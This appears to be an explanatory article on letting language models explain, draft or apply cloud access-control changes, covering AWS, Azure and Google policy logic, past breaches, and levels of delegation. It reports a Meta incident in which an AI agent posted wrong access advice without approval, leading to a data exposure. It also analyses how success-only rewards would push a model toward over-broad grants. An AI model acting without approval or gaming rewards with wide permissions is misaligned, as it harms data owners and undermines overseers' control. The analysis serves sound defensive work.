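# Using language models to advise on or carry out identity and access management changes

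## How access is decided and what a model can be asked to change

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a computing system that decides who may do what to which data and services. In the large commercial clouds, where companies rent storage and computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the customer sets the rules for these decisions in short text documents. Someone has to edit those documents whenever a program needs access to a new folder or a contractor leaves. People increasingly ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to explain a document, draft a new one, or make the change itself. Each document is usually easy to read, and most of the difficulty comes from how the documents combine.

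### How a cloud decides a request

An access request has four parts, which Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) write as a tuple (δ, a, r, e) in *CloudFix*, a system for repairing faulty access settings. Here δ is the principal making the request, a is the action requested, r is the resource to be acted on, and e is the circumstances, such as the time or the network address the request comes from. A principal can be a person, a program or a service. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call a principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system".

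A policy is a written set of rules for answering such requests. Much of the research on models and access control uses the policy language of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which a policy consists of statements. Each statement has an effect (Allow or Deny) and a list of actions. It usually also has a list of resources, and it may include a principal, conditions, or both. AWS gives the example of a statement that lets a user read a confidential store of files only after signing in with more than one form of proof. If the user has not done so, the statement does not apply.

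The rule for combining statements is short. AWS (2025) refuses every request by default, allows a request only if some statement explicitly allows it, and lets an explicit Deny override any Allow. (The account's root user is an exception, since it starts with full access.) Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, put this in symbols. For a policy P made up of rules ρ, the request succeeds if and only if

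∃ρᵢ ∈ P : ρᵢ(δ, a, r, e) = Allow  and  ∄ρⱼ ∈ P : ρⱼ(δ, a, r, e) = Deny

The order of the statements therefore does not matter. Adding an Allow statement either widens access or leaves it unchanged, and adding a Deny statement either narrows access or leaves it unchanged.

Even a policy with two statements can be hard to read correctly. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants to publish certain songs and lyrics. The first statement allows anyone to read everything, and the second denies everyone access to anything that does not match `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` or `lyrics/A1/*.txt`. The policy does what the musician wants, but the reader has to work out that only files matching one of those patterns remain readable.

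### A nightly job and a draft that is slightly too wide

Take a company, Acme, that keeps its files in S3, the AWS storage service. Every night a program takes on a role called ReportJob and builds a financial report. A role is a named bundle of permissions that a principal can hold or can take on for a time. To do its work ReportJob must read the objects (S3's word for files) under `finance/2026/` in a bucket, or container, named `acme-data`. This policy, which an administrator would attach to the role, grants that and no more:

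```json
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/finance/2026/*" }] }
```

Acme asks a model to write the policy, and the model returns this:

```json
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/finance/*" }] }
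```

The second version lacks five characters, `2026/`. AWS defines the asterisk in a resource name as matching any combination of characters, including slashes. Folders do not limit the match, because S3 has none. AWS explains that a bucket is a flat collection of objects and that the console imitates folders by splitting the objects' names at the slashes. The model's draft therefore covers every object whose name begins with `finance/`, including the 2025 accounts, any payroll folder, and anything a colleague puts there next year.

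Neither version lets the program list what the bucket contains. Listing requires a separate permission from reading an object, `s3:ListBucket`, which AWS's *How Amazon S3 works with IAM* ties to the bucket itself and not to the objects in it. Either policy will therefore work only if the program already has the names of the files it needs.

Vatsa and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in general terms. A model asked to let developers read project files might write `project-*` where the right pattern was `project-data/*`. A model asked about "S3 buckets for logs and backups" might allow access to any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name. These are illustrations, not measured error rates, but they show that such a draft can pass a quick review because it is valid, is on the right subject, and permits everything the requester asked for.

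### Why one file never tells the whole story

Replacing the wide policy with the narrow one may still change nothing. What ReportJob can actually do, its effective access, depends on every policy that applies to it, and AWS has nine types. These are the ones most likely to matter here:

| Policy | Where an administrator or program sets it | Effect on ReportJob |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | On the role | Grants access |
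| Resource policy | On the bucket | Grants access |
| Trust policy | On the role | Determines who may take on the role |
| Permissions boundary | On the role | Caps access, grants none |
| Session policy | In the call that takes on the role | Caps access for that session, grants none |
| Service control policy (SCP) | On an account or group of accounts | Caps what the account's principals can do, grants none |
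| Resource control policy (RCP) | On an account or group of accounts | Caps what anyone can do to the account's resources, grants none |

SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries are guardrail policies: limits that a central team sets above the individual grants. Within a single account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, identity and resource policies add up, while the limits intersect with them. For a role that the bucket policy names, the result is

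effective access = ((identity ∪ resource) ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ SCP ∩ RCP) − explicit denies

where a limit that nobody has set drops out. Suppose the bucket policy on `acme-data` already lets ReportJob read `finance/*`. Then correcting the identity policy achieves nothing, because an Allow in either place is enough. Or suppose an SCP permits no S3 actions at all. Then the correct policy fails, and the person who asked for it may have no way of seeing why. AWS tells users to ask their organization's administrator whether an SCP or RCP is blocking a request. A model that works with that user's permissions has the same blind spot, and one that has only the text of a single policy sees less still.

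Reading a single policy file can easily give the wrong idea of who has access, even in AWS's own documentation. *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) gives the example of a user called Carlos, whose bucket has a policy that allows him every S3 action. The text says this policy specifies that only Carlos can access the bucket. That is wrong by the rule AWS gives alongside the example, because another user in the account can also access the bucket if their identity policy allows it. Keeping other users out would require a Deny statement.

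The formula has exceptions, and a model that has learned only the general pattern can get them wrong. If the bucket policy names one session of the role instead of the role itself, the boundary and the session policy limit that grant only if they contain an explicit Deny. If the bucket and the role are in different accounts, the bucket policy and the role's identity policy must both allow the request.

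Trust policies add access that the formula does not show. In AWS a role is both an identity, which can do things, and a resource, which others can use. Suppose a model edits ReportJob's trust policy so that the whole account, rather than only the nightly program, may take on the role, and leaves the role's permissions unchanged. Everyone in the account with permission to take on roles can now read the finance files, even though no policy that mentions those files has changed.

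### Lists, roles and attributes, and the other clouds

The access control list (ACL) is the oldest way of deciding access that is still in wide use. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as a list of the principals authorized to have access to some object. Network engineers also use the term for the lists on routers and firewalls that determine which traffic may pass. AWS uses it more narrowly, for a list on a resource that can admit principals from other accounts but never from the resource's own account. A model that applies the textbook definition to AWS will wrongly assume that an ACL can admit principals from the same account.

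Role-based access control groups permissions into roles, so an administrator can give someone the role of database reader instead of granting each permission separately. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in guidance for US federal agencies, define attribute-based access control as deciding a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. AWS implements it with tags, which are labels that administrators put on principals and resources. A single rule can then let any program tagged "finance" read any data with the same tag. Under such a rule, changing a tag changes access without changing the policy text.

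Azure, Microsoft's cloud, controls access mainly through roles. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* divides a grant into a principal, a role and a scope, which can be a single resource, a resource group, a subscription or a management group containing several subscriptions. Grants are cumulative, so if a user holds the powerful Contributor role across a subscription, giving them the weaker Reader role on one of its resource groups has no effect. Azure checks for denials first, but Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments* says that customers cannot create these directly, only through a feature called deployment stacks. The AWS practice of granting access broadly and then making exceptions with Deny statements therefore does not carry over. An Azure role can list actions to exclude (`NotActions`), but this only removes them from that role, and a second role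 can still grant them.

Google Cloud attaches one allow policy to each resource, and everything beneath that resource inherits it. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* explains that the effective policy is the union of those on the resource and on the project, folder and organization above it. A narrow grant on one storage bucket therefore does little to limit a principal that already has broader access through the project. Customers can also write up to 500 deny policies per resource, as well as principal access boundary policies, which restrict the resources a principal is eligible to reach. A request has to get past all of these policies.

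### Least privilege, and errors that make no noise

The principle of least privilege is the standard for judging any of these grants. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted for a computer security course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and they added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

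A change can miss the standard by giving access the task does not need (an over-grant), such as ReportJob's reach into the 2025 accounts, or by withholding access the task needs (an under-grant). Over-grants are harder to notice. The nightly job produces the same report under the narrow policy and the wide one, with no error in either case. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that mistakes that open unwanted paths "will not be noticed during normal use", because normal use does not include attempts at improper access. A mistake that refuses permission is soon noticed. They were writing about flaws in the mechanism that enforces access, but the argument applies equally to errors in policies.

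AWS's example policy for Carlos grants him too little access. It denies him everything that matches `*log*`, which AWS intends to block buckets used for logging. The pattern also matches an object called `catalog.csv` in his own bucket, so he would discover the problem the first time he tried to open it. The musician's policy could instead grant too much access. If someone deleted its Deny statement while tidying up, everything that statement covers would become public, and the mistake could go unnoticed because every song would still play.

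This difference pushes people toward granting too much. Hall and colleagues describe a common workaround that they consider risky: administrators allow every S3 action to avoid refusals and plan to narrow the policy later. AWS advises starting with a minimum set of permissions and adding more as needed, though it also offers the option of starting with broad permissions and then monitoring. A model that gets its feedback from error messages is also pushed toward broad policies, because widening the policy makes the error go away.

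Refusing access can also cause harm. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed computers exist to hold information, where a refusal leaves the user no worse off than before. When software controls physical things, a refusal can be disastrous. His example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to take back control from the anti-stall software. A milder example in a cloud account is an on-call engineer whose role lacks permission to stop a runaway process. Missing permissions can also go unnoticed for a long time, since a role that exists only to restore backups may be broken for a year before anyone needs it.

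### From request to rollback, and how much to hand over

An access change passes through eight steps, though a hurried team may skip some of them. For ReportJob they look like this:

1. Request: the finance team asks for the nightly report to have this year's files.
2. Specification: someone turns that into a statement exact enough to test. ReportJob may read objects under `finance/2026/` in `acme-data`, and nothing else in the bucket.
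3. Draft: a person or a model writes the policy.
4. Check: software compares the draft with the specification, either by trying sample requests or by working out logically everything the draft allows.
5. Review: a person decides whether the change should go ahead.
6. Application: someone with authority over permissions puts the policy into force.
7. Monitoring: the team watches for refusals, and for access that nobody expected.
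8. Rollback: if the change was wrong, the team restores the earlier policy. This closes the opening but does not bring back files that somebody has already copied.

A model can take part in most of these steps, at one of four levels of delegation. At the first, *explain*, it describes what existing policies allow or why a request failed, and changes nothing. A misleading explanation can still do harm, because an administrator who reads that the wide draft gives "read access to the 2026 finance files" may well approve it. At the second, *draft*, the model writes the policy, and people check it and apply it with their own credentials. At the third, *apply after approval*, the model can make the change itself, but only after a person has approved that particular change. At the fourth, *apply unattended*, the model makes the change without approval, and people find out afterwards only if they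 check. The right level for a change depends largely on how much damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it.

The biggest step is from the second level to the third, because the software running the model then becomes a principal that can alter access. AWS sorts policy actions into five classes: List, Read, Write, Permissions management and Tagging. A model that applies access changes needs at least one Permissions management action, and a principal that can rewrite policies may be able to rewrite its own unless a guardrail policy prevents it. Where access depends on tags, permission to change tags can also let a principal alter access, even though AWS classifies it separately.

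## What access mistakes have cost and how people come to make them

An excessive grant like the one in Acme's first draft does no harm until somebody uses it. In two well-documented cases, a single grant exposed far more than its task required, once to a thief and once to anyone who followed a download link. People made both mistakes without help from a language model. The cases are a useful starting point for judging one, because the fair comparison is with the administrators who do this work now, and they make many errors.

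### Capital One: what the firewall's role could read

In March 2019 an intruder copied credit card applications from the cloud storage of Capital One, a US bank. The bank found out on July 17, when a stranger emailed to report leaked data on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Martini (2019), the FBI agent on the case, reconstructs the theft in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* using the bank's logs and the GitHub file, which contained three commands and a list of more than 700 storage buckets.

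The bank ran a web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website, on a server in AWS. A mistake in the firewall's settings let an outsider pass commands through it. The first command obtained temporary credentials for the firewall's role. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that these came from the metadata service, which provides credentials to programs running on a cloud server. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF) because the outsider gets a server to make a request for them. The second command used the role to list the bank's buckets, and the third copied data from those the role had permission to read.

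Accounts differ on how many buckets the role could read. Krebs on Security reports that it could list and read the files in any bucket, while Martini says only that the commands extracted data from some of the 700. Either way, the role could read the credit applications. The copied data included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) puts the number of affected customers at about 100 million. Amazon later told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that the permissions were "likely broader than intended" (quoted in Stella, 2019, *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach*).

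The bank's logs support that judgment. According to Martini, the role did not normally list buckets. Between January 1 and July 20, 2019, it opened one of the stolen files only once, on the day of the theft. Records for one file don't prove that the role never needed any of the stolen data, but records like these would have given an administrator good reason to ask whether it did. AWS already offered a tool, Access Advisor, for finding roles with more permissions than they need.

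The intruder got in through the firewall flaw, but the role's permissions determined how much data could be taken. If Capital One had left the credit-application buckets out of the firewall role's policy, the same flaw and stolen credentials would have yielded little. The flaw was common. Prosecutors allege that the intruder scanned for servers with similar firewall mistakes and copied data from more than 30 organizations, in each case from the storage that the stolen credentials could open. The indictment also alleges that the intruder used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency, which restricting access to storage would not have prevented.

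Amazon told Krebs on Security that its access management and metadata services did not cause the breach in any way. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, two senators replied that Amazon shared responsibility because it had failed to secure its services against SSRF. The firewall flaw and the metadata service's design both helped the intruder obtain the credentials, but neither changed what the role was permitted to do. databreachcost.pages.dev's *Capital One 2019*, an unsigned case history and so a weak source, lists an $80 million regulatory penalty and a $190 million settlement with customers.

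### Microsoft: a download link to a whole storage account

Microsoft's AI researchers wanted to let the public download some image-recognition models, so they put a link in a GitHub repository. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed web address that gives anyone who has it access to data in Azure storage. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023. Its *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes what the token allowed.

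Whoever creates such a token chooses its scope, its permissions and its expiry date. All three were too generous:

| Setting | What the downloads needed | What the token gave |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model files | The entire storage account |
| Permissions | Reading | Full control, including deleting and overwriting |
| Expiry | A date soon enough to prompt a review | October 6, 2051 |

The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. An attacker could also have used the full control to replace the models with malicious versions. Because the models' file format can run code when a user loads it, those versions could have infected people who trusted Microsoft's repository. Microsoft said no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk, according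 to The Record's *Microsoft exposed terabytes of data*.

It is not publicly known why somebody chose the whole account, but Wiz explains why nobody noticed. The user's browser signs the token with the account's key, and Azure doesn't log the event or keep a record of the token. An administrator therefore had no list of tokens to inspect, and the account's settings still made it look private. To cancel the token, Microsoft had to replace the key that signed it, which disables every other token signed with the same key.

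The dates fit the pattern that people notice refused access more readily than excessive access. The researchers published the token on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it by thirty years. The excessive scope, which broke nothing, stayed in place for almost three years until Wiz reported it.

Restricting the token's scope to the container with the models would have kept the backups private. Read-only permission would have prevented tampering but left the backups readable, and an earlier expiry date would only have shortened the exposure. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything shared externally, which would have protected the backups even if the token had been just as permissive. Wiz sells tools for finding such tokens and advertises them in the same article, but Microsoft also called the token overly permissive.

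### What the breach reports count

Two cases cannot show how common these mistakes are, so the usual place to look is an annual breach report, of which Verizon's is the best known. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines a breach as an incident in which unauthorized people gain access to sensitive, protected or confidential data. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). They took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Outside organizations supply some of the data. One is the Center for Internet Security, which has contributed for 13 years, according to its *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The sample therefore depends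 on what contributors detected and recorded, and it is not a random selection of companies.

Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of the breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that this is the first time in the report's 19 years that exploitation has overtaken stolen credentials. Credential abuse accounted for 13% (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both figures describe how attackers got in, but excessive permissions usually matter after that. For example, a table of entry points would list the Capital One breach under its firewall and omit the role that could read the applications.

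The word "misconfiguration" is similarly ambiguous. The Capital One complaint and Amazon's letter both use it for the firewall, and the letter adds that broad permissions made matters worse. Wiz uses it for a token with too wide a scope. A percentage for "misconfiguration" could include any of these, so it can't show how often people granted too much access unless the publisher separates them.

ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the 2026 edition of IBM's annual study of breach costs examined 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $6 million worldwide, $11.5 million in the United States and $3.04 million in South Africa. The American figure rose 11% in a year, which IBM attributes to higher regulatory fines and business costs. These averages cover all kinds of breach, so they do not show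 the typical cost of giving someone too much access.

IBM and Verizon sell security services, and Positive Technologies sells security products. This is a reason to be careful with the causes they emphasize, though not to reject their counts.

### Why a share of breaches is not an error rate

Even a perfect count of breaches that involved excessive permissions would not reveal how often people get an access change wrong. Suppose people make N changes in a year, a fraction e of them grant too much, and a fraction q of those over-grants contribute to a breach that somebody counts. If there are B breaches in total, the share that involves over-grants is

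s = (N × e × q) / B

A breach report can show at best how many breaches came from access mistakes, but comparing administrators with a model requires knowing how often administrators make those mistakes. For example, if administrators grant too much access in 5% of a million changes, and one in 10,000 of those mistakes leads to a breach, there will be five breaches. There will also be five if they grant too much access in 50% of the changes and one in 100,000 of those mistakes leads to a breach. The breach report would look the same in both cases, even though the administrators make ten times as many mistakes in the second.

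A cause's share of breaches can also change when the number of breaches it causes stays the same. If attackers exploit more software vulnerabilities, the total number of breaches rises and the share for every other cause falls. The drop in credential abuse to 13% does not by itself mean that attackers stole fewer passwords.

A human baseline has to come from studies that start with the changes or the policies. The closest is *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017), which studied cases where software refused access to someone who should have had it. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that administrators resolved 38.1% of these problems with an insecure change that granted too much access. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people take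 problems they could not solve alone, so the rate for all such repairs may be lower. It may be lower still for a planned grant like ReportJob's, where nothing is broken.

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) examined 193 public configurations of widely used web applications and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them, or 37%. The maintainers confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44. The 37% figure is close to Xu's only by coincidence, because each configuration results from many changes and one bad change is enough to make it vulnerable.

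Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, examined policies that developers had written in three specialized policy languages for 228 software projects on GitHub. Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the policies failed the official validation tool for their language. These failure rates are surprisingly high, but an invalid policy is not necessarily too broad, and some may grant no access at all. A language model could write valid policies more often than these developers did and still fail validation often. The rates also don't show how often valid policies allow too much access.

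### How a broad grant ends the complaint

An access-denied problem usually begins when a user cannot do their job. The administrator then has to work out who was refused, what they were trying to do, and to which data. This can be hard. Many web applications, for example, connect to the database through a single account of their own, so the account name doesn't identify the person who complained.

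Server software often gives administrators little help in working out why access was refused. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, under default settings, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code where a program refuses access produced no log message. The messages that did appear often left out essential information. In PostgreSQL, a database system with 12 distinct levels of privilege, 65% of the messages did not name the action refused. An administrator who reads only that permission was denied for a certain table has to guess which privilege to grant, and may grant them all to be sure of including the right one.

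In one case, a user could not download a video from a file server, and the log recorded only "Permission Denied". The cause was a setting called `deny_file`, which blocked files whose names matched a pattern. The administrator did not know this and tried several other changes, some of which gave more users access without solving the problem.

Xu and colleagues found that many of the insecure changes in their study came from this kind of trial and error, and argue that inadequate feedback is a fundamental reason for it. Trial and error tends to produce broad grants, because the user stops complaining after the first change that lets the failed request through, even if that change also allows other access.

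Better log messages make a large difference. Shen and colleagues built SecLog, a tool that helps developers add the missing details to their programs' logs, and tested it with 32 system administrators on six real access problems. With the original messages, 27 of the administrators' fixes granted too much access. With the improved messages, only one did, and diagnosis took 64.2% less time. The researchers were testing their own tool, and on server software rather than cloud policies, but a drop from 27 to one is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that most of these administrators were willing to make a narrow change once they knew what it was.

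Lack of expertise adds to the problem. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, told Krebs on Security that working in AWS takes specialized knowledge that is "hard to learn and hard to get right". Rich Mogull, who founded a cloud security firm, added that the people who move a company's systems to the cloud are often software developers with little background in security. In an article for the Internet Society, researchers who analyzed more than 251,000 security and privacy posts on the programmers' site Stack Overflow traced cloud configuration troubles to technical errors, poor usability and insufficient support. Vatsa and colleagues point out that administrators often struggle to verify what their own policies allow.

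### Which of these pressures act on a model

These studies observed people, so applying their findings to models is inference. The pressure that carries over most directly is a test of success that detects too little access but not too much. If a developer trains a model on access tasks and rewards it whenever the task succeeds, the narrow and wide versions of ReportJob's policy both receive the full reward.

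The wide policy can even get a higher average reward. Suppose a model is unsure which files a program needs, and its narrow policy has a probability p of covering them all. If the reward is 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise, the narrow policy gets p on average and a sufficiently wide one gets 1, so training favors the wide policy whenever p is less than 1. A penalty c for granting too much access reverses this if c is greater than 1 − p. When p is 0.9, any penalty above 0.1 is enough, but the scorer has to detect the excess access to apply it, and can't do that just by running the program.

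A model gets the same vague error messages as a person. If it can apply changes, it can also try them much faster, and may go through ten in the time an administrator needs for one. Language models also learn from large amounts of public text. If that text includes forum threads like those in Xu's study, it includes many fixes that work by granting too much access. Experiments are needed to find out whether models repeat such advice.

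Other pressures are weaker for a model or push it in the opposite direction. It has no backlog of tickets, although a prompt may describe a matter as urgent. It can also investigate with less effort. Shen and colleagues note that most system administrators do not read source code, yet for 70.8% to 100% of the log messages they studied, depending on the program, the details missing from the message were available in the function that checked access. A model with the source code could look there before proposing a change.

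Their experiment could also be used to test a model. A researcher could give the model the same six problems, first with the original log messages and then with the improved ones, and count the fixes that grant too much access each time. If the count fell as sharply as it did for the administrators, better error messages would be the obvious remedy. If the model still granted too much access when the log included the exact setting to change, the cause would more likely be its training or instructions.

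## Deciding how much of a change to hand to the model

Administrators often grant too much access, so keeping a model out of the work isn't automatically the safe choice. It makes more sense to decide which parts of a change to hand over. Each level of delegation saves someone work but also removes a chance for them to notice a mistake.

| Level | What it saves | New way to fail | Last check before access changes |
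|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Reading policies and logs | Somebody acts on a wrong explanation | The person who acts on it |
| Draft | Writing the policy | A valid draft grants too much and looks right | The person who applies it |
| Apply after approval | Carrying out the change | An approver accepts a bad change, or the model applies something the approver didn't see | The approver |
| Apply unattended | Waiting for a person | A wrong change takes effect at once, perhaps many times over | Software limits outside the model |

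### Explain: advice that a person carries out

Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's service for managing identities and sign-ins, has several features at this level. In November Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of one that recommends the role with the fewest privileges for the task when someone needs a powerful role temporarily. Another, the Access Review Agent, helps reviewers decide whether colleagues should keep their access. Microsoft explains that the agent saves a recommendation with its reasons and that the final decision is made under the reviewer's identity, although that doesn't prove the reviewer thought about it.

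The best evidence that good advice can help a lot comes from a trial of Entra's Conditional Access Optimization Agent. Conditional Access policies set what users must do to sign in, such as give a second proof of identity. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 freelance identity administrators and showed the agent's suggestions to 79 of them, chosen at random. All participants worked on a simulated small organization and could use web searches and other AI tools. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

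| Task | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find which standard policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a gradual rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bring new users under existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Total accuracy rose by 48%, and the time needed to reach a given accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers work for Microsoft and were testing its product, but they assigned people at random and the differences are large.

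Even with the agent, people's scores allow for many errors. They scored only 0.46 on finding missing policies, a measure that penalizes both overlooked gaps and policies wrongly called missing. On the last task, anyone who chose the right policy and at least half of the right users got full marks, so someone with a perfect score could have left many new users unprotected. The trial tested people with the agent's suggestions but never the agent alone, so it supports using the agent to advise administrators but can't show that it could replace them. Bono and colleagues also say they didn't measure whether people came to rely on the agent too much.

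### The Meta incident

In March 2026 a Meta employee followed wrong advice from an AI agent and exposed sensitive data to colleagues. The Information, a technology news site, first reported the story from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

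A second employee acted on the inaccurate answer, and for almost two hours employees without authorization could reach large amounts of company and user data. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Accounts differ on how far the agent acted by itself. The Information calls it a rogue agent that took action without approval. *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* (Landymore) quotes a reply from Meta's spokesperson that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Both accounts can be true, because the agent posted without permission and a person then made the change that exposed the data. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) leaves out the forum and describes an engineer who asked the agent for help directly.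 That version omits an important part of the failure, which is that the engineer who prompted the agent had no chance to stop the answer from being posted.

Meta told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled", as ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports. The company also said that the data did not leak outside Meta and that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. These are Meta's own assurances about what employees did with the data, and the company does not dispute that the wrong people could open it.

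Meta blamed the employee. Its spokesperson said that a disclaimer identified the author as a bot, that the employee's reply showed they knew this, and that other checks would have prevented the exposure. Other checks probably would have prevented it, but that is a reason not to depend on each reader to make them. Readers who see a disclaimer know that a machine wrote the advice, but they still have to work out whether it is correct.

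Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" because a human trusted its output. The main lesson for advice-only use is that taking away a model's permission to change access doesn't limit the damage from its advice, because whoever follows the advice acts with their own permissions. A company therefore needs to check the change itself, whether the idea came from a model, a colleague or a forum. It should also require approval before a model posts advice, since a forum post can reach people who don't know what information the advice was based on.

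News accounts describe the advice only in general terms, so it isn't clear which setting the employee changed or whether a policy checker would have caught the mistake. A single incident also can't show how often such advice is wrong, because the news doesn't cover cases where it was correct.

### Draft: policies that wait for a person

The agent from Microsoft's trial now works at this level unless a customer changes its settings. It checks the organization's policies every 24 hours for gaps and overlaps. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, it cannot by default create a policy, even in report-only mode, where Entra records what the policy would have done without enforcing it. The agent suggests the policy, and an administrator has to approve it before it is created.

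In the January 2026 version of the same page, the default setting let the agent create report-only policies without approval. By June, Microsoft had turned this off by default, though customers can turn it back on. In both versions, a person has to approve a report-only policy before Entra enforces it.

Microsoft automatically gives the agent the `Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO` permission, which, judging by its name, lets it create report-only policies. By default, a product setting stops the agent from using it. An administrator can change that setting without granting any new access, so an audit has to check the setting as well as the permissions to detect the change.

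AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that translates plain-language rules into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. These rules determine which tools an AI agent may use, so the service wouldn't write ReportJob's storage policy. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot drafts that kind of policy from a program's source code.

Having a model draft a policy saves an administrator from remembering the syntax and the names of hundreds of actions. But an administrator who writes ReportJob's policy by hand has to decide what comes after `finance/`, a choice they may never consider if they receive a finished draft. The person who applies the draft is still the last check, and the draft can change only what that person's own permissions allow.

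### Apply after approval: who presses the button

Customers can also set the Conditional Access agent to carry out changes. In a preview feature, the agent files each suggestion as a change request in ServiceNow, a system companies use to track such work. The request gives the type of policy, the users or groups affected and the reasons. Once somebody approves it, the agent can make the change automatically. The approver relies on the agent's own account of the change, so a misleading explanation can lead directly to a wrong policy.

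A customer should also find out which identity makes the approved change. The permissions Microsoft lists for the agent include creating report-only policies, but none obviously covers editing a policy already in force. If the change relies on another identity, that identity's permissions determine how much damage it can do.

In December Microsoft (2026) described a newer preview, the Identity Risk Reduction Agent, which recommends policies to protect users' accounts against phishing and other attacks. Administrators approve its recommendations in Microsoft Perception, which then coordinates the changes. The new policies start in report-only mode. When the agent responds to attacks an organization has already suffered, Perception creates separate policies and leaves the organization's existing ones unchanged.

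Adding a sign-in policy is a relatively safe change to hand to the model. A user has to satisfy every Conditional Access policy that applies, so a new one can add a requirement but can't remove one, much like a new Deny statement in AWS. Editing or merging existing policies can weaken them. A good record with new sign-in policies is therefore weak evidence of how well the same agent would write a policy like ReportJob's, where every new Allow statement can widen access.

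Once a policy is ready to enforce, the agent can plan a five-phase rollout, starting with small groups where the policy should cause little trouble and moving to larger ones. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* explains that an administrator can edit the groups, and manually starts the rollout and each new phase. The rollout pauses if the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase.

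This safeguard can detect a policy that is too strict but not one that is too weak, since a weak policy blocks hardly anyone. It can also miss a serious problem in a small team. If a phase covers 200 people who each sign in once and the policy locks out five on-call engineers, it blocks only 2.5% of sign-ins, and the rollout continues.

Approval becomes a weaker check as requests pile up and people start accepting them without reading them. Making the change is often the quickest part of the work, so automating it may save little time if the approver reads each request carefully.

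### Apply unattended: limits in place of a reviewer

Microsoft has apparently scaled back the unattended changes it offered. In December 2025, an administrator could start a phased rollout and have the agent complete the remaining phases automatically, but the June 2026 instructions describe only the manual buttons. The one remaining automatic change returns the policy to report-only mode if fewer than 90% of sign-ins succeed. This lets people get back to work, but it also switches off the protection the policy was adding.

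Another preview, the Application Lifecycle Management Agent, has an identity with the access it needs to create and disable applications. Microsoft also says the agent provides recommendations, but does not make clear whether a person must approve each change. A customer should find out before turning it on.

Many companies already let AI act without approval, according to a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026). Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and about three in ten organizations would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey covers all kinds of work, so it doesn't show how many companies let agents change permissions.

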